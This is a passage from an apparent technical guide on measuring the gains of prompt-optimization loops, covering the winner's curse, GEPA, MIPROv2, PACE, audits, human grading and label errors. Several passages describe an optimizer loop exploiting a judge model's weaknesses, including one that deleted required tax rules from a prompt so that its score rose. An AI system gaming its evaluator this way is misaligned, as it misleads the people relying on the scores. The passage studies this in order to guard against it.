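A single round on fresh items is simpler than a real loop, which reuses its selection set for many rounds. For their main study, Hu and Tang wrote down the design and the hypotheses before the first run. In each of four settings, they ran the basic loop eight times with 16, 64 and 256 selection items, for 20 rounds each. The table compares the smallest and largest selection sets, with all figures in points. The gap is the final prompt's score on the selection set minus its accuracy on the 600 held-out items. The real gain is the improvement on the held-out items.

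| Model and task | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The gap was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant everywhere except on Banking77, where it fell just short of significance. The gap differs somewhat from the overstatement because the starting prompt may also have scored unusually high or low on the selection items by chance. After subtracting the starting prompt's own gap, Hu and Tang found that the overstatement in the second half of the runs averaged 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

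Real gains clearly grew with the selection set only on TREC, by 10.5 points for the small model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K the difference was well within chance. On Banking77 the loop produced no real gain at any selection-set size, although its own score rose by 12.5 points with 16 items. A larger selection set made the reported number more accurate in every setting, but it led to a better prompt only where the optimizer had written better prompts to choose from.

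Hu and Tang repeated the experiment to check whether the result depended on using older models and a one-sentence starting prompt. This time they used the newer Qwen3.5 4B and started from a competent prompt that one of its earlier runs had produced. With 16 items, the average reported gain was 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the real changes were −1.5 and 0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. They added half of these runs after seeing the results of the first half, so the significance tests are only exploratory, but both halves showed the same pattern. A company that already has a decent prompt is in much the same position, so most of the further gain it measures on a small selection set may be luck.

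### What reuse does to later rounds

When a candidate wins partly by luck, its recorded score includes that luck. Every later candidate has to beat that score on the same items and may not be as lucky. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*.

In their records, changes accepted in the first round with 16 items had their gains overstated by 9.1 points on average. This is close to the 9.0 points given by the formula when it is adjusted for the acceptance rule and uses estimates from earlier runs. Later changes had to beat an incumbent that had already won on the same items. Their gains were overstated by only 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 that the formula gives for fresh items. Each later acceptance therefore added less false progress than the first, but still increased the total.

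Lock-in makes a simple acceptance rule stricter than it looks, which could protect the incumbent from harmful rewrites or block real improvements. In the exploratory runs, the share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in the last ten. The share that beat it by more than 1.8 points on the held-out items also fell, from 32% to 2.3%, so most of the late rejections were probably correct. Another 14% of the late candidates had smaller gains, too small to distinguish from zero with 600 items.

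Hu and Tang tried drawing new selection items in every round instead of reusing the same ones, in one setting with three runs and 64 items per round. With new items, the loop accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and 39% of them were harmful, compared with 25% with reused items. The real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The runs with new items also had fewer valid candidates per round, and three runs are too few to be conclusive. Still, these results give no reason to expect better prompts from new selection items, even for a project that can obtain the extra labels.

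### GEPA and MIPROv2

GEPA and MIPROv2 return the candidate with the best score on the selection set, so the winner's curse applies to them too. Hu and Tang ran both five times per condition, with Qwen3.5 4B as the target model and Qwen3.8 27B as the optimizer. The GEPA results below are for a budget of 1,000 rollouts. "Reported" is the gain on the selection set and "real" is the gain on 600 other items, both in points.

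| Optimizer and task | Reported, 16 items | Real, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Real, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, the gain that a user sees when GEPA finishes was about twice the real gain on TREC and more than 15 times the real gain on Banking77. These figures don't cast doubt on the gains that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA, because they measured those on separate test items.

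GEPA's real gains were no larger with 256 selection items than with 16, partly because scoring each candidate on 256 items uses so many rollouts. After 1,000 rollouts, GEPA had found only three candidates with 256 items. With 16, it rewrote prompts about ten times as often. The small set gave poor measurements but left room for far more search, and the two effects roughly canceled out. A longer run of 2,250 rollouts gave the same result. With 16 items, the pool grew to 91 candidates and the real gain on TREC was 18.5 points, compared with 9 candidates and 19.0 points with 256 items. The reported gain with 16 items had risen to 45.0 points.

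MIPROv2 tests the effect of the selection set more cleanly, because it writes all its instructions before choosing among them. On TREC, the larger set doubled the real gain and did better in all five pairs of runs. On Banking77, the instructions barely differed in quality, so the choice mattered little. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for the top score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the starting prompt.

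People often run GEPA with small sets. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a run with 24 selection tasks and gives 20 to 100 as the usual range. The final test uses 500 other tasks, all on topics that GEPA didn't see. A separate test of that size makes a small selection set much less of a problem.

### PACE: betting on a candidate

Since most candidates are harmful, a loop might do better to require stronger evidence before accepting one. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a rule based on betting. The loop runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same items and ignores every item that both pass or both fail. Each remaining item counts as a win for the candidate if it passes and a loss if it fails.

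An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of it on a win each time:

> after a win: wealth × 1.5
>
> after a loss: wealth × 0.5
>
> accept the candidate as soon as wealth ≥ 20

Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so acceptance takes at least eight wins. With one loss, it takes ten wins. If the items run out first, PACE rejects the candidate.

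The threshold of 20 comes from the error rate the user will tolerate, here 1 in 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, wins are at most as likely as losses, and the gambler's wealth can't grow on average. No more than one such gambler in 20 can then reach 20, because otherwise those gamblers alone would hold more than all the gamblers together had staked. This is true however often the loop checks the wealth, so PACE can stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20. An ordinary significance test no longer guarantees its error rate if the user keeps checking and stops when the result looks favorable.

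The guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates may accept up to five of them on average. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee fails when a loop first picks the best of several candidates on the same items, or reuses the items over many rounds. ZayxShawn acknowledges the reuse and relies on experiments to show that the rule still works.

Those experiments used small Qwen2.5 models, 40 reused selection items and 120 separate items for checking each accepted change. In the first kind of run, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it would bring one large gain. Accepting any higher score led to about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no improvement on the separate items. PACE accepted only the one real improvement. With the 1.5B model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points with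 little variation between runs, while accepting any higher score gained an average of 54 points and varied widely.

In the second kind of run, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied randomly between attempts. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, although the largest lost none. PACE accepted almost no changes, and accuracy stayed the same.

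### Why stricter rules didn't improve whole runs

Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules in their main study. McNemar's test, an older relative of PACE's comparison, accepts the best candidate only if its wins outnumber its losses by more than chance would explain. Select-then-confirm picks the winner on half of the selection items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The third rule calculates how large a measured gain has to be, given how good the optimizer's proposals usually are. In its simplest form, which ignores the shared error, it accepts a candidate if:

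> measured gain > −μ · e² / s²

Here μ is the average true gain of a proposal, which is negative when most proposals are harmful. If the average proposal loses 5 points and the other values match the earlier example, the threshold is 26 points with 16 items and 1.6 points with 256 items.

None of these rules beat the simple one over whole runs. With 16 items, the calculated threshold ended 2.1 points below the simple rule on average, and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, though both differences could be due to chance. McNemar's test did much worse on TREC, ending 7.4 points below the simple rule with the 1.5B model and 12.3 points below with the 7B model.

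The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because the possible gains differed so much in size. ZayxShawn planted an improvement of 57 points or more, which on 40 items comes to over 20 extra passes. Any reasonable test would detect that. On TREC, progress came in smaller steps. A typical first rewrite was 5 to 7 points better, or about one extra pass in 16, which no strict test can confirm. In eight runs with the 1.5B model, McNemar's test accepted two changes, while the simple rule accepted 22. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller improvement of 18 points, PACE also gained less than the simple rule, 14 points compared with 18.

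PACE can also miss modest gains. A candidate that wins 60 of 100 disagreements is probably better, and a standard test would accept it. But after 60 wins and 40 losses, a gambler who stakes half their wealth each time has only about 3% of their starting wealth left. The gambler's wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. With a smaller stake, PACE would detect small improvements more easily but need more wins to accept a large one.

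The papers' results agree in cases where there was nothing to gain. On Banking77 with 16 items, the loop using McNemar's test accepted no changes and lost nothing, while the loop using the simple rule lost 0.6 points. That loss was smaller than in ZayxShawn's second kind of run, probably in part because of lock-in, since Hu and Tang's loop stored each prompt's results and a prompt that scored high by luck kept its score and was hard to replace. In ZayxShawn's runs, the answers varied between attempts, so even an unchanged prompt had repeated chances to look better.

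Hu and Tang tested PACE itself on single decisions with fresh items, but not over whole runs. With 16 items, the average decision under the simple rule lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while PACE raised it by 0.02, mainly by rejecting almost everything. With 128 items, the simple rule gained 0.50 points per decision and PACE gained 0.43. Strictness helped when the measurements were poor and the items were fresh, but this benefit disappeared in whole runs on a reused set. The pooled comparison for the calculated threshold could reliably detect an advantage of 3.2 points, so a smaller one remains possible.

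A stricter rule also doesn't replace a separate measurement. With 16 items, the final scores under select-then-confirm and the calculated threshold were still 10 to 22 points above held-out accuracy. Scoring the first and last prompts on as few as 64 unused items removes this bias on average.

### Audits of published gains

Several groups have tried to measure how much these problems affect published results. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of reporting a winner's score on the same items used to select it. They tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on math and law exam questions, using two search methods and four budgets. The winner's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value.

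That reference score comes from SIREN, the paper's own method. SIREN repeatedly splits the items at random, uses one part to assign weights to the shortlisted candidates, and scores the weighted mixture on the other part. The weights hardly favor better candidates, since one that is 10 points more accurate gets only about 11% more weight. The reference score is therefore close to the shortlist's average, so a good winner should score above it even without luck. The same paper also reports a more direct comparison, in which a single winner is picked on one part of the items and scored on the other. The usual winner's score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this for every combination of subject and search method, and that gap is probably closer to the effect of luck.

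This matters for Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' finding that winners' scores can reverse the conclusion about whether tuning helped. In one case, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on math with its default prompt and 21.4% with the winning prompt. They count the apparent gain as an error because their reference score is 19.3%, below the default prompt's score. But a single winner scored on separate items averaged 21.1%, so the tuned prompt may well have been better.

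Scores can also move when the model hasn't changed. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested the same untrained model twice on 200 math problems, with the randomness setting at zero. It appeared to have learned 6 problems and forgotten 9. The main cause was the server processing many requests together, which can slightly alter the calculations. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. In another test, the model got 128 attempts at each competition problem. In the second round, it solved 7 of the 25 problems it had never solved in the first, and a common measure of learning would have counted all seven as new abilities.

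Xu and colleagues studied methods that train a model's weights, so their figures don't carry over to prompt loops, but a project can still use their remedy, which is to run the unchanged pipeline several times and see how much the score moves. Hu and Tang noticed the same instability on GSM8K, where the starting prompt's accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3% between runs. In that setting, a 3-point gain from one run each of the old and new prompts would be very weak evidence that the new prompt is better.

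*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) applies a similar check to GEPA and another optimizer, SkillOpt, by comparing reported gains with those that chance alone would produce. Two runs each had a reported gain of 6.0 points on their selection items. For one run, chance alone would have produced a larger gain more than half the time, and the gain on the test items was only 0.4 points. The other run's gain was larger than 95% of the gains expected from chance, and its gain on the test items was 4.4 points. Two runs can't establish a general rule, but they show that the same reported gain can be more or less reliable depending on the noise in the scores.

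Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether a rewritten pipeline is worth its cost. A loop runs every task many times, and the same computing budget could pay for several attempts at each task with the original pipeline. They compared the two uses of a fivefold budget on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and averaged the success rates of three models:

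| Method | No tests available | Tests available |
|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Rewritten pipeline, one attempt | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Original pipeline, best of five attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |

Without tests, the model itself picked the best attempt. Repeated attempts did better with or without tests, but reaching 82.0% requires a test for every new task, which most real work doesn't have. Repeated attempts also multiply the cost of every future task, whereas a company pays for a better pipeline once. The comparison is still a serious problem for papers that credit a better design with gains that more attempts could have produced.

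Wang and colleagues then split the tasks into 45 for rewriting, 10 for selection and 34 for the final test. The average success rate on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after rewriting. Each test task is worth about 3 points, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement, and ten selection tasks give the loop little chance of picking the best version. The result still contrasts with the 21-point rise that *Self-Harness* reports on similar tasks, with a different model and an acceptance rule that used the "held-out" tasks.

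Rewriting did help on long computer games. In the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out unfamiliar rules by playing. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its own instructions, notes and tools raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same number of moves. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. These games give constant feedback and leave much room for improvement. But the models adapted their pipelines to each game separately, so the gains don't show that a rewritten pipeline would work on a new game.

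A single run can mislead as well. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, repeated experiments on web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and consult them later. These agents have no acceptance rule, so the winner's curse doesn't apply, but early accidents can still affect all later tasks. On 180 tasks involving the software site GitLab, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without notes and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank, one of the note-taking methods. Across two methods and 12 groups of tasks, note-taking increased the variation in 17 of 24 cases. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, but a reported gain of a few points from one run of each version could easily be due to chance.

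The order of the tasks also affected the result. In the usual order, which runs roughly from easy to hard, ReasoningBank raised the average success rate on the WebArena benchmark by 1.5 points, which was within the noise. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the success rate was 4.5 points below that of the agent without notes.

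## What people must check, and how human labels go wrong

Testing on fresh items removes, on average, the advantage the winner got from luck, but somebody still has to decide which outputs are good. The term "human-checked" covers several kinds of work, and some provide much better evidence than others.

### From blind grading to filled-in labels

The strongest human check is to have experts grade outputs without knowing which version of the pipeline wrote them. The support company could mix 100 old replies with 100 new ones, remove anything that identifies the version, and have staff pass or fail each reply. Staff who hope the new version is better then can't favor it. The difference between the two pass rates is a direct estimate of the true gain, and its accuracy is limited only by the number of replies and the staff's mistakes.

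Experts can instead write the right answers in advance, and a program can check outputs against them. This keeps the experts from favoring a version they have never seen, but they can't anticipate every good answer. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SpreadsheetBench v2, a set of spreadsheet tasks with reference solutions. One task was to fix typed-in numbers that should have been formulas. A model replaced one such number with a link to another cell that held the same value. The benchmark's program failed the output, partly because the reference solution had left that number unchanged. So although a match with the written answer is good evidence that an output is right, a mismatch may only mean that the model found a different right answer.

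In a weaker check, people confirm or correct labels that a model has already assigned. This is faster, but the model's label can sway the checker. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which people trusted AI systems too much. In the earlier example of 200 replies, the judge passed 12 of the 15 bad ones. If staff see "pass" beside each of those 12 and overturn only half, six bad replies keep a pass that a human has approved. All six are the kind of reply that the judge overrates, so a loop that has exploited the judge would also score too well on these labels.

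A project can measure this effect by having people grade a random subset of the items before they see the model's label. If they disagree with the model much more often on that subset, the labels are swaying them. Biddulph and Carroll avoided the problem when they tested their judge models. Two people each labeled 120 cases independently, using the judges' instructions. They agreed with each other 93% of the time, so the judges' 88% agreement with them was nearly as high as a second person's.

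In the weakest form of human checking, people label a few items and a model labels the rest, as in Wahi's code suite. Wahi admits that this puts a model in the position his paper argues against, but says the alternative was no benchmark. His model matched the engineers closely on the 15 directories used to tune it, but nobody measured its error on the other 39, where it was probably larger. Labels like these can reveal a large drop in quality, but they can't establish who is right when a judge model's scores differ from people's.

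### Drawing the items

The items should come from real use wherever possible. In his guide to building tests, *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*, Martin (2026) recommends starting with records of real use, then bug reports and support tickets, then five to ten handwritten cases, and only then invented ones. He warns against choosing items because today's model fails them, since the set then measures one model's weaknesses. A person should be able to explain why an item is hard before including it. But items from real use may be too easy, because users tend to ask for what they expect to work.

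Some cases are too rare for a random draw to include many of them, yet mistakes on them are costly. Suppose 5% of the support company's emails are refund disputes. A random draw of 300 emails would contain about 15. The company could instead draw 100 disputes and 200 other emails, and then weight each group by its share of real use:

> estimated pass rate = Σ (group's share of real use) · (pass rate among its graded items)

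If staff pass 60 of the 100 disputes and 170 of the 200 others, the raw pass rate is 230 out of 300, or 77%. The weighted estimate is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 85%, or about 84%. The company should also report the 60% separately, because if the next version passed only 40% of disputes, the weighted estimate would fall by one point.

The weights work only if the company drew cases at random within each group and knows how common each group is. Handwritten cases and old bug reports have no such weights, so the company should score them separately.

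Granqvist and colleagues also deliberately included extra questions that require several tools when they tested their drug-discovery judge, because they expected people and the judge to disagree more on those. They didn't re-weight the results, so their agreement figures describe a harder mix than the full question set. Zhen and colleagues tuned their judge on the items it was least certain about, but measured the result on a separate test set split off at random. A score on the uncertain items alone would be weak evidence of how the judge performs on ordinary ones.

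### Writing the guide and settling disagreements

Graders need written instructions on what counts as a pass. By Martin's test, an item is good if two experts would reach the same verdict and the task states everything the grader checks. "The reply gives the delivery date from the order record" meets this standard better than "the reply is helpful".

Graders can disagree even when they have a written guide. In a study by Granqvist and colleagues, five experts graded 30 of the assistant's answers with the definitions always on screen. They agreed fairly well on whether an answer was complete, with a Fleiss's kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two graders) of 0.63. For relevance, clear structure and staying within the assistant's scope, kappa was only 0.12 to 0.27. One grader marked 1 answer as failing on scope, while another marked 13. They had probably read the definition differently,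 and adding more graders wouldn't make the definition clearer.

The researchers also repeated five of the questions, not counting the repeats among the 30. Graders gave the same score both times in 82% of cases. Five questions allow only a rough estimate, but we can hardly expect a judge model to agree with people more often than they agree with themselves.

A second grader helps most when the mistakes are slips. If two graders each slip on 5% of replies, independently of each other, they disagree on 9.5% of replies. A third grader with the same error rate can settle the disagreements, which leaves about 0.7% of the final labels wrong. A second grader won't reveal a mistake if both graders have misunderstood the guide in the same way, because they will give the same wrong label.

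Double grading doubles the reading time, so it makes sense to try it on a sample first. If the graders nearly always agree, one is enough for the rest. If they often differ, they should record their separate verdicts, discuss the reasons and fix the guide before they continue. The senior engineers in Wahi's project settled differences by consensus. Granqvist and colleagues took the majority vote or, in a tie, the lowest score. That rule penalizes a version whose outputs divide the graders, which may be sensible in drug discovery. A project should choose its rule before it sees the results.

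### Criteria that change during grading

Even a careful grading guide may need to change once people see the outputs. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use a tool that builds automatic checks from their grades. The task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. Five participants wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another was unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

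People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover some of their criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Their study was small and used a task that wasn't the participants' own, so it doesn't show how much drift would change a pass rate. They argue that more time wouldn't end the drift, but they didn't test this.

If staff grade all the old version's replies first and all the new version's a week later, they may become more lenient in between, and this drift will make the new version look better than it is. Mixing the replies in random order spreads the drift across both versions. Staff should also practice on both versions' replies to feedback-set emails, so that they find most of the criteria missing from the guide before the real grading begins. If the guide still changes later, they have to regrade the earlier replies.

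Hasanbeig and colleagues automate part of this search for missing criteria by comparing several models' attempts at the same task. In their example, a user wants a column of totals. One model enters formulas, and another pastes in the numbers, which won't update if the data changes. Comparing the two attempts shows that the criteria should cover formulas. In an experiment on 259 tasks, comparing attempts from three model families led to revised criteria for 29 tasks. For 20 of those, the earlier criteria had passed a check against one model's attempt.

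AI agents then audited 19 of those 20 revisions and judged 11 better, four worse and four neutral. Some of the worse revisions accepted a mistake that all three models had made. Comparing attempts can show where a guide is incomplete, but people still have to decide what it should require.

Graders can also start to apply a criterion differently while its wording stays the same. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) discusses this shift in training that changes a model's weights, and proposes measuring it as one minus the correlation between the original and current scores for the same outputs. The measure is still untested. A project can check its human graders in a similar way by mixing some previously graded replies into each new batch. Judge models need such checks too. According to an Anthropic engineering article, the video-editing company Descript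 periodically calibrates its LLM graders against people, using criteria that its product team wrote.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Some disagreements remain however carefully people grade. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls it *rating indeterminacy* when a single grader could find several verdicts on an item reasonable. This can happen when context is missing or the guide doesn't fully define the quality being graded.

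Graders usually have to pick one verdict, which hides whether they found both reasonable. Suppose ten staff members grade a reply that offers a voucher instead of a refund, and four pass it. The other six may be sure that the reply is bad, or all ten may think that either verdict is defensible, and six happened to choose "fail". The votes are the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that it's impossible to tell from such votes how many graders found both verdicts reasonable, unless the graders were instructed what to do in that case. The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and instruct graders to use it whenever both pass and fail are reasonable. Alternatively, graders can mark every verdict they consider reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call a *response set*.

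Comparing judges with people's forced choices rather than their response sets can change which judge looks best. In a test on toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges when the researchers used forced choices. When they used response sets instead, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions to allow or block comments were 30% less consistent with people's. The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers nine judges and 11 tasks, puts the largest such loss at 31%. However, the researchers didn't have people's actual response sets and reconstructed them from forced choices under a range of assumptions. The results therefore show how misleading forced choices can be, but don't establish how misleading they usually are.

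For these items, "ground truth" can mean the share of competent people who would pass the output, or the set of verdicts they would accept, but not a single correct verdict. A company that needs one number has to add a rule for the unclear cases. Guerdan and colleagues would leave the choice of rule to whoever uses the scores, since someone filtering toxic comments, for example, may want to block every doubtful one.

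The support company could report its pass rate twice, counting "maybe" as a failure and then as a pass. Suppose staff pass 120 of 200 old replies and mark 24 as "maybe", then pass 150 of 200 new replies and mark 20 as "maybe". The pass rate rises from 60% to 75% under the first rule and from 72% to 85% under the second. The gain is 15 or 13 points, so the unclear cases hardly affect the conclusion. If the gain appeared under only one rule, the company would have to decide what it wants from such replies before drawing a conclusion.

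### Wrong labels inside a loop

Other labels are wrong, and a loop that optimizes against them can make the pipeline worse. In one of Wahi's contract suites, a program converted reviewers' feedback into labels by searching the records for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, the program labeled the clause as acceptable, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement was labeled "compliant" although it lacked tax clauses that local rules required. The target model correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm.

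The optimizer then treated the correct warning as an error to fix. It deleted the tax rules from the prompt, and the score rose. The reviewer had made no mistake, and the comment that contradicted the label was still in the records. Comparing a sample of labels with the reviewers' comments would have been an easy way to find the fault.

Well-known test sets contain many wrong labels too. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten common test sets, and at least 6% for the ImageNet image collection. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice set from which Biddulph and Carroll built their hinted questions. They estimated that 6.5% contain errors, such as a wrong answer key or an unclear question.

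In a more recent audit by Hasanbeig and colleagues, agents reviewed the 19 revised spreadsheet criteria and judged the reference solution itself wrong in 11 cases. The method had selected tasks where models disagreed with the criteria, so 11 in 19 is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. If the agents were right, at least 4% of the 259 tasks have a faulty reference, but no person confirmed their findings.

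A label is worth rechecking when several models' answers differ from it, or when every version fails the item, which Martin considers a common sign of an impossible or ambiguous task. But a project that rechecks only failures will correct the label errors that lowered its score and keep those that raised it, so it should also recheck a random sample of passes.

### Why fallible people are still a useful check

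Human grading is expensive, and people disagree, change their criteria and record wrong labels. A final human check is still useful because the loop hasn't been searching for changes that exploit those graders' mistakes. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends many automatically graded questions over fewer hand-graded ones, accepting a slightly weaker signal from each. This is reasonable advice for a selection set, where a loop needs thousands of verdicts.

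If graders have the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions, the earlier formula for the judge score gives:

> measured gain = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) · true gain

With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, a true gain of 20 points is measured as 17, and no gain is measured as none, apart from chance. Constant error rates can shrink the measured gain but can't create one. The exploited judge in the earlier example could show a false gain because the loop had lowered its specificity, but the loop had no chance to do this to the staff.

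This reply depends on keeping the human-checked items and their labels out of the loop. In Wahi's system, the models that diagnose failures and write changes never receive the held-out cases. A team can still leak information from those cases into the loop in other ways. If people grade five finished versions and the team releases the one with the highest score, it has used the human-checked set for selection. If the team tunes the judge on those labels, the judge may learn the graders' mistakes, and the next run of the loop can exploit them.

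Human graders may also share some of the judge's weaknesses. If confident wording impresses both, a loop that has exploited the judge may produce replies that mislead graders too. Graders then need to check the facts, for example by opening the order record.

Hiding items from the loop doesn't help if their labels have the same faults as the ones it used. If Wahi's team had set aside some of the contracts after the faulty import, their labels would have been inverted too, and the pipeline without its tax rules would have scored well on them. A reviewer rereading the contracts would have noticed the missing tax clauses.

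## Estimating the true gain from few human labels

The support company's score rose from 66% to 84% according to its judge model, and the staff have time to read at most a few hundred replies. They can estimate the true gain from their own labels alone, or use those labels to correct the judge's verdicts on all 1,000 replies. Either way, they need to know how far off the estimate could be.

### Grading both versions on the same items

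The simplest estimate uses people's verdicts alone. Staff grade both versions' replies to the same n emails, and the measured gain is the difference between the two pass rates. An email counts as +1 if only the new reply passes, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if the verdicts match. Hu and Tang give the uncertainty of the average:

> standard error of the gain = √(v / n)
>
> v = q − Δ²

Here q is the share of items on which the two versions get different verdicts, and Δ is the true gain. The variance v is the average of the squared values, q, minus the square of their average, Δ².

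Suppose the verdicts differ on 20% of emails and the true gain is 5 points. Then v is 0.1975, and with 64 emails the standard error is 5.6 points, larger than the gain itself. The company needs about 316 emails for a 5-point gain to be two standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. Even then, the measured gain would fall below the threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching it, the company needs about 640 emails.

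The number of items depends far more on the size of the gain than on q:

| True gain | Items needed if q = 10% | If q = 20% | If q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 36 | 76 | 156 |
| 5 points | 156 | 316 | 636 |
| 2 points | 996 | 1,996 | 3,996 |

A small edit to the prompt changes few outputs, so q is low. A new pipeline that rewrites every reply may have a much higher q. In Hu and Tang's runs, v ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2.

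Using the same emails for both versions saves a lot of work. If staff graded the old replies on one set of emails and the new replies on another, some of the difference would come from one set being easier. With pass rates of 60% and 65%, they would need about 750 emails for each version instead of the same 316 for both.

With few items, the method for calculating the interval also matters. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods in simulations with fewer than 100 items. For two versions with pass/fail verdicts, he recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary item that only the new version passes and one that only the old version passes. If 9 of 64 emails pass only with the new version and 3 only with the old, the measured gain is 9.4 points and the 95% interval runs from −2 to 20. Arawjo warns against the popular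 bootstrap, which resamples the collected items many times to estimate how much the result varies. On paired pass/fail data, its 95% intervals contained the true difference less than 95% of the time, even with 100 items.

### The 64-item audit

Hu and Tang tested how well a small set of unused items corrects the gain a loop reports. They scored two prompts from each loop, the starting prompt and the one reached after 19 rounds, on items the loop had never used for selection. With 64 such items, this takes 128 scored outputs. A loop with 16 selection items scores up to 1,280 outputs while choosing its candidates, so the audit adds a tenth to that number.

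They compared each estimate with the gain on 300 other held-out items. The table gives the typical error in points, calculated as the square root of the average squared error:

| Estimate of the gain | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own report | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| The loop's report, reduced for luck | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Audit with 16 unused items | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
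| Audit with 64 unused items | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit with 128 unused items | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

With 16 selection items, the loop's estimate of its own gain was 10.8 points too high on average, because of the winner's curse. The 64-item audit removed this bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But the true gain in these runs averaged only 6.2 points, so a single audit could easily have shown no gain or twice the true gain. Hu and Tang estimate that confirming gains of a few points takes a few hundred items, which agrees with the arithmetic above.

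The method in the second row of the table needs no extra items. It uses the loop's own scores to estimate how much of each winner's lead was luck, and subtracts that share. This removed nearly all the bias on average, but for a given model and task the correction could be up to 8.5 points off in one direction or 5.8 in the other. With 16 selection items, its typical error matched that of a 16-item audit.

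With 256 selection items, the loop's own report was closer to the truth than even the 128-item audit, though it was still biased by 1.8 points. The support company would still have reason to run the audit, because its loop's report also contains the judge's errors, which more items won't reduce.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Grading both versions' replies to 316 emails means reading 632 replies, which takes over 30 hours at three minutes each. The judge has already graded every reply, so combining its verdicts with a smaller number of human ones would be useful.

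One method comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. It starts from the earlier formula for the judge score. Collecting the terms that contain the true pass rate p gives:

> judge score = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) · p

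Solving for p gives the correction:

> p = (judge score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

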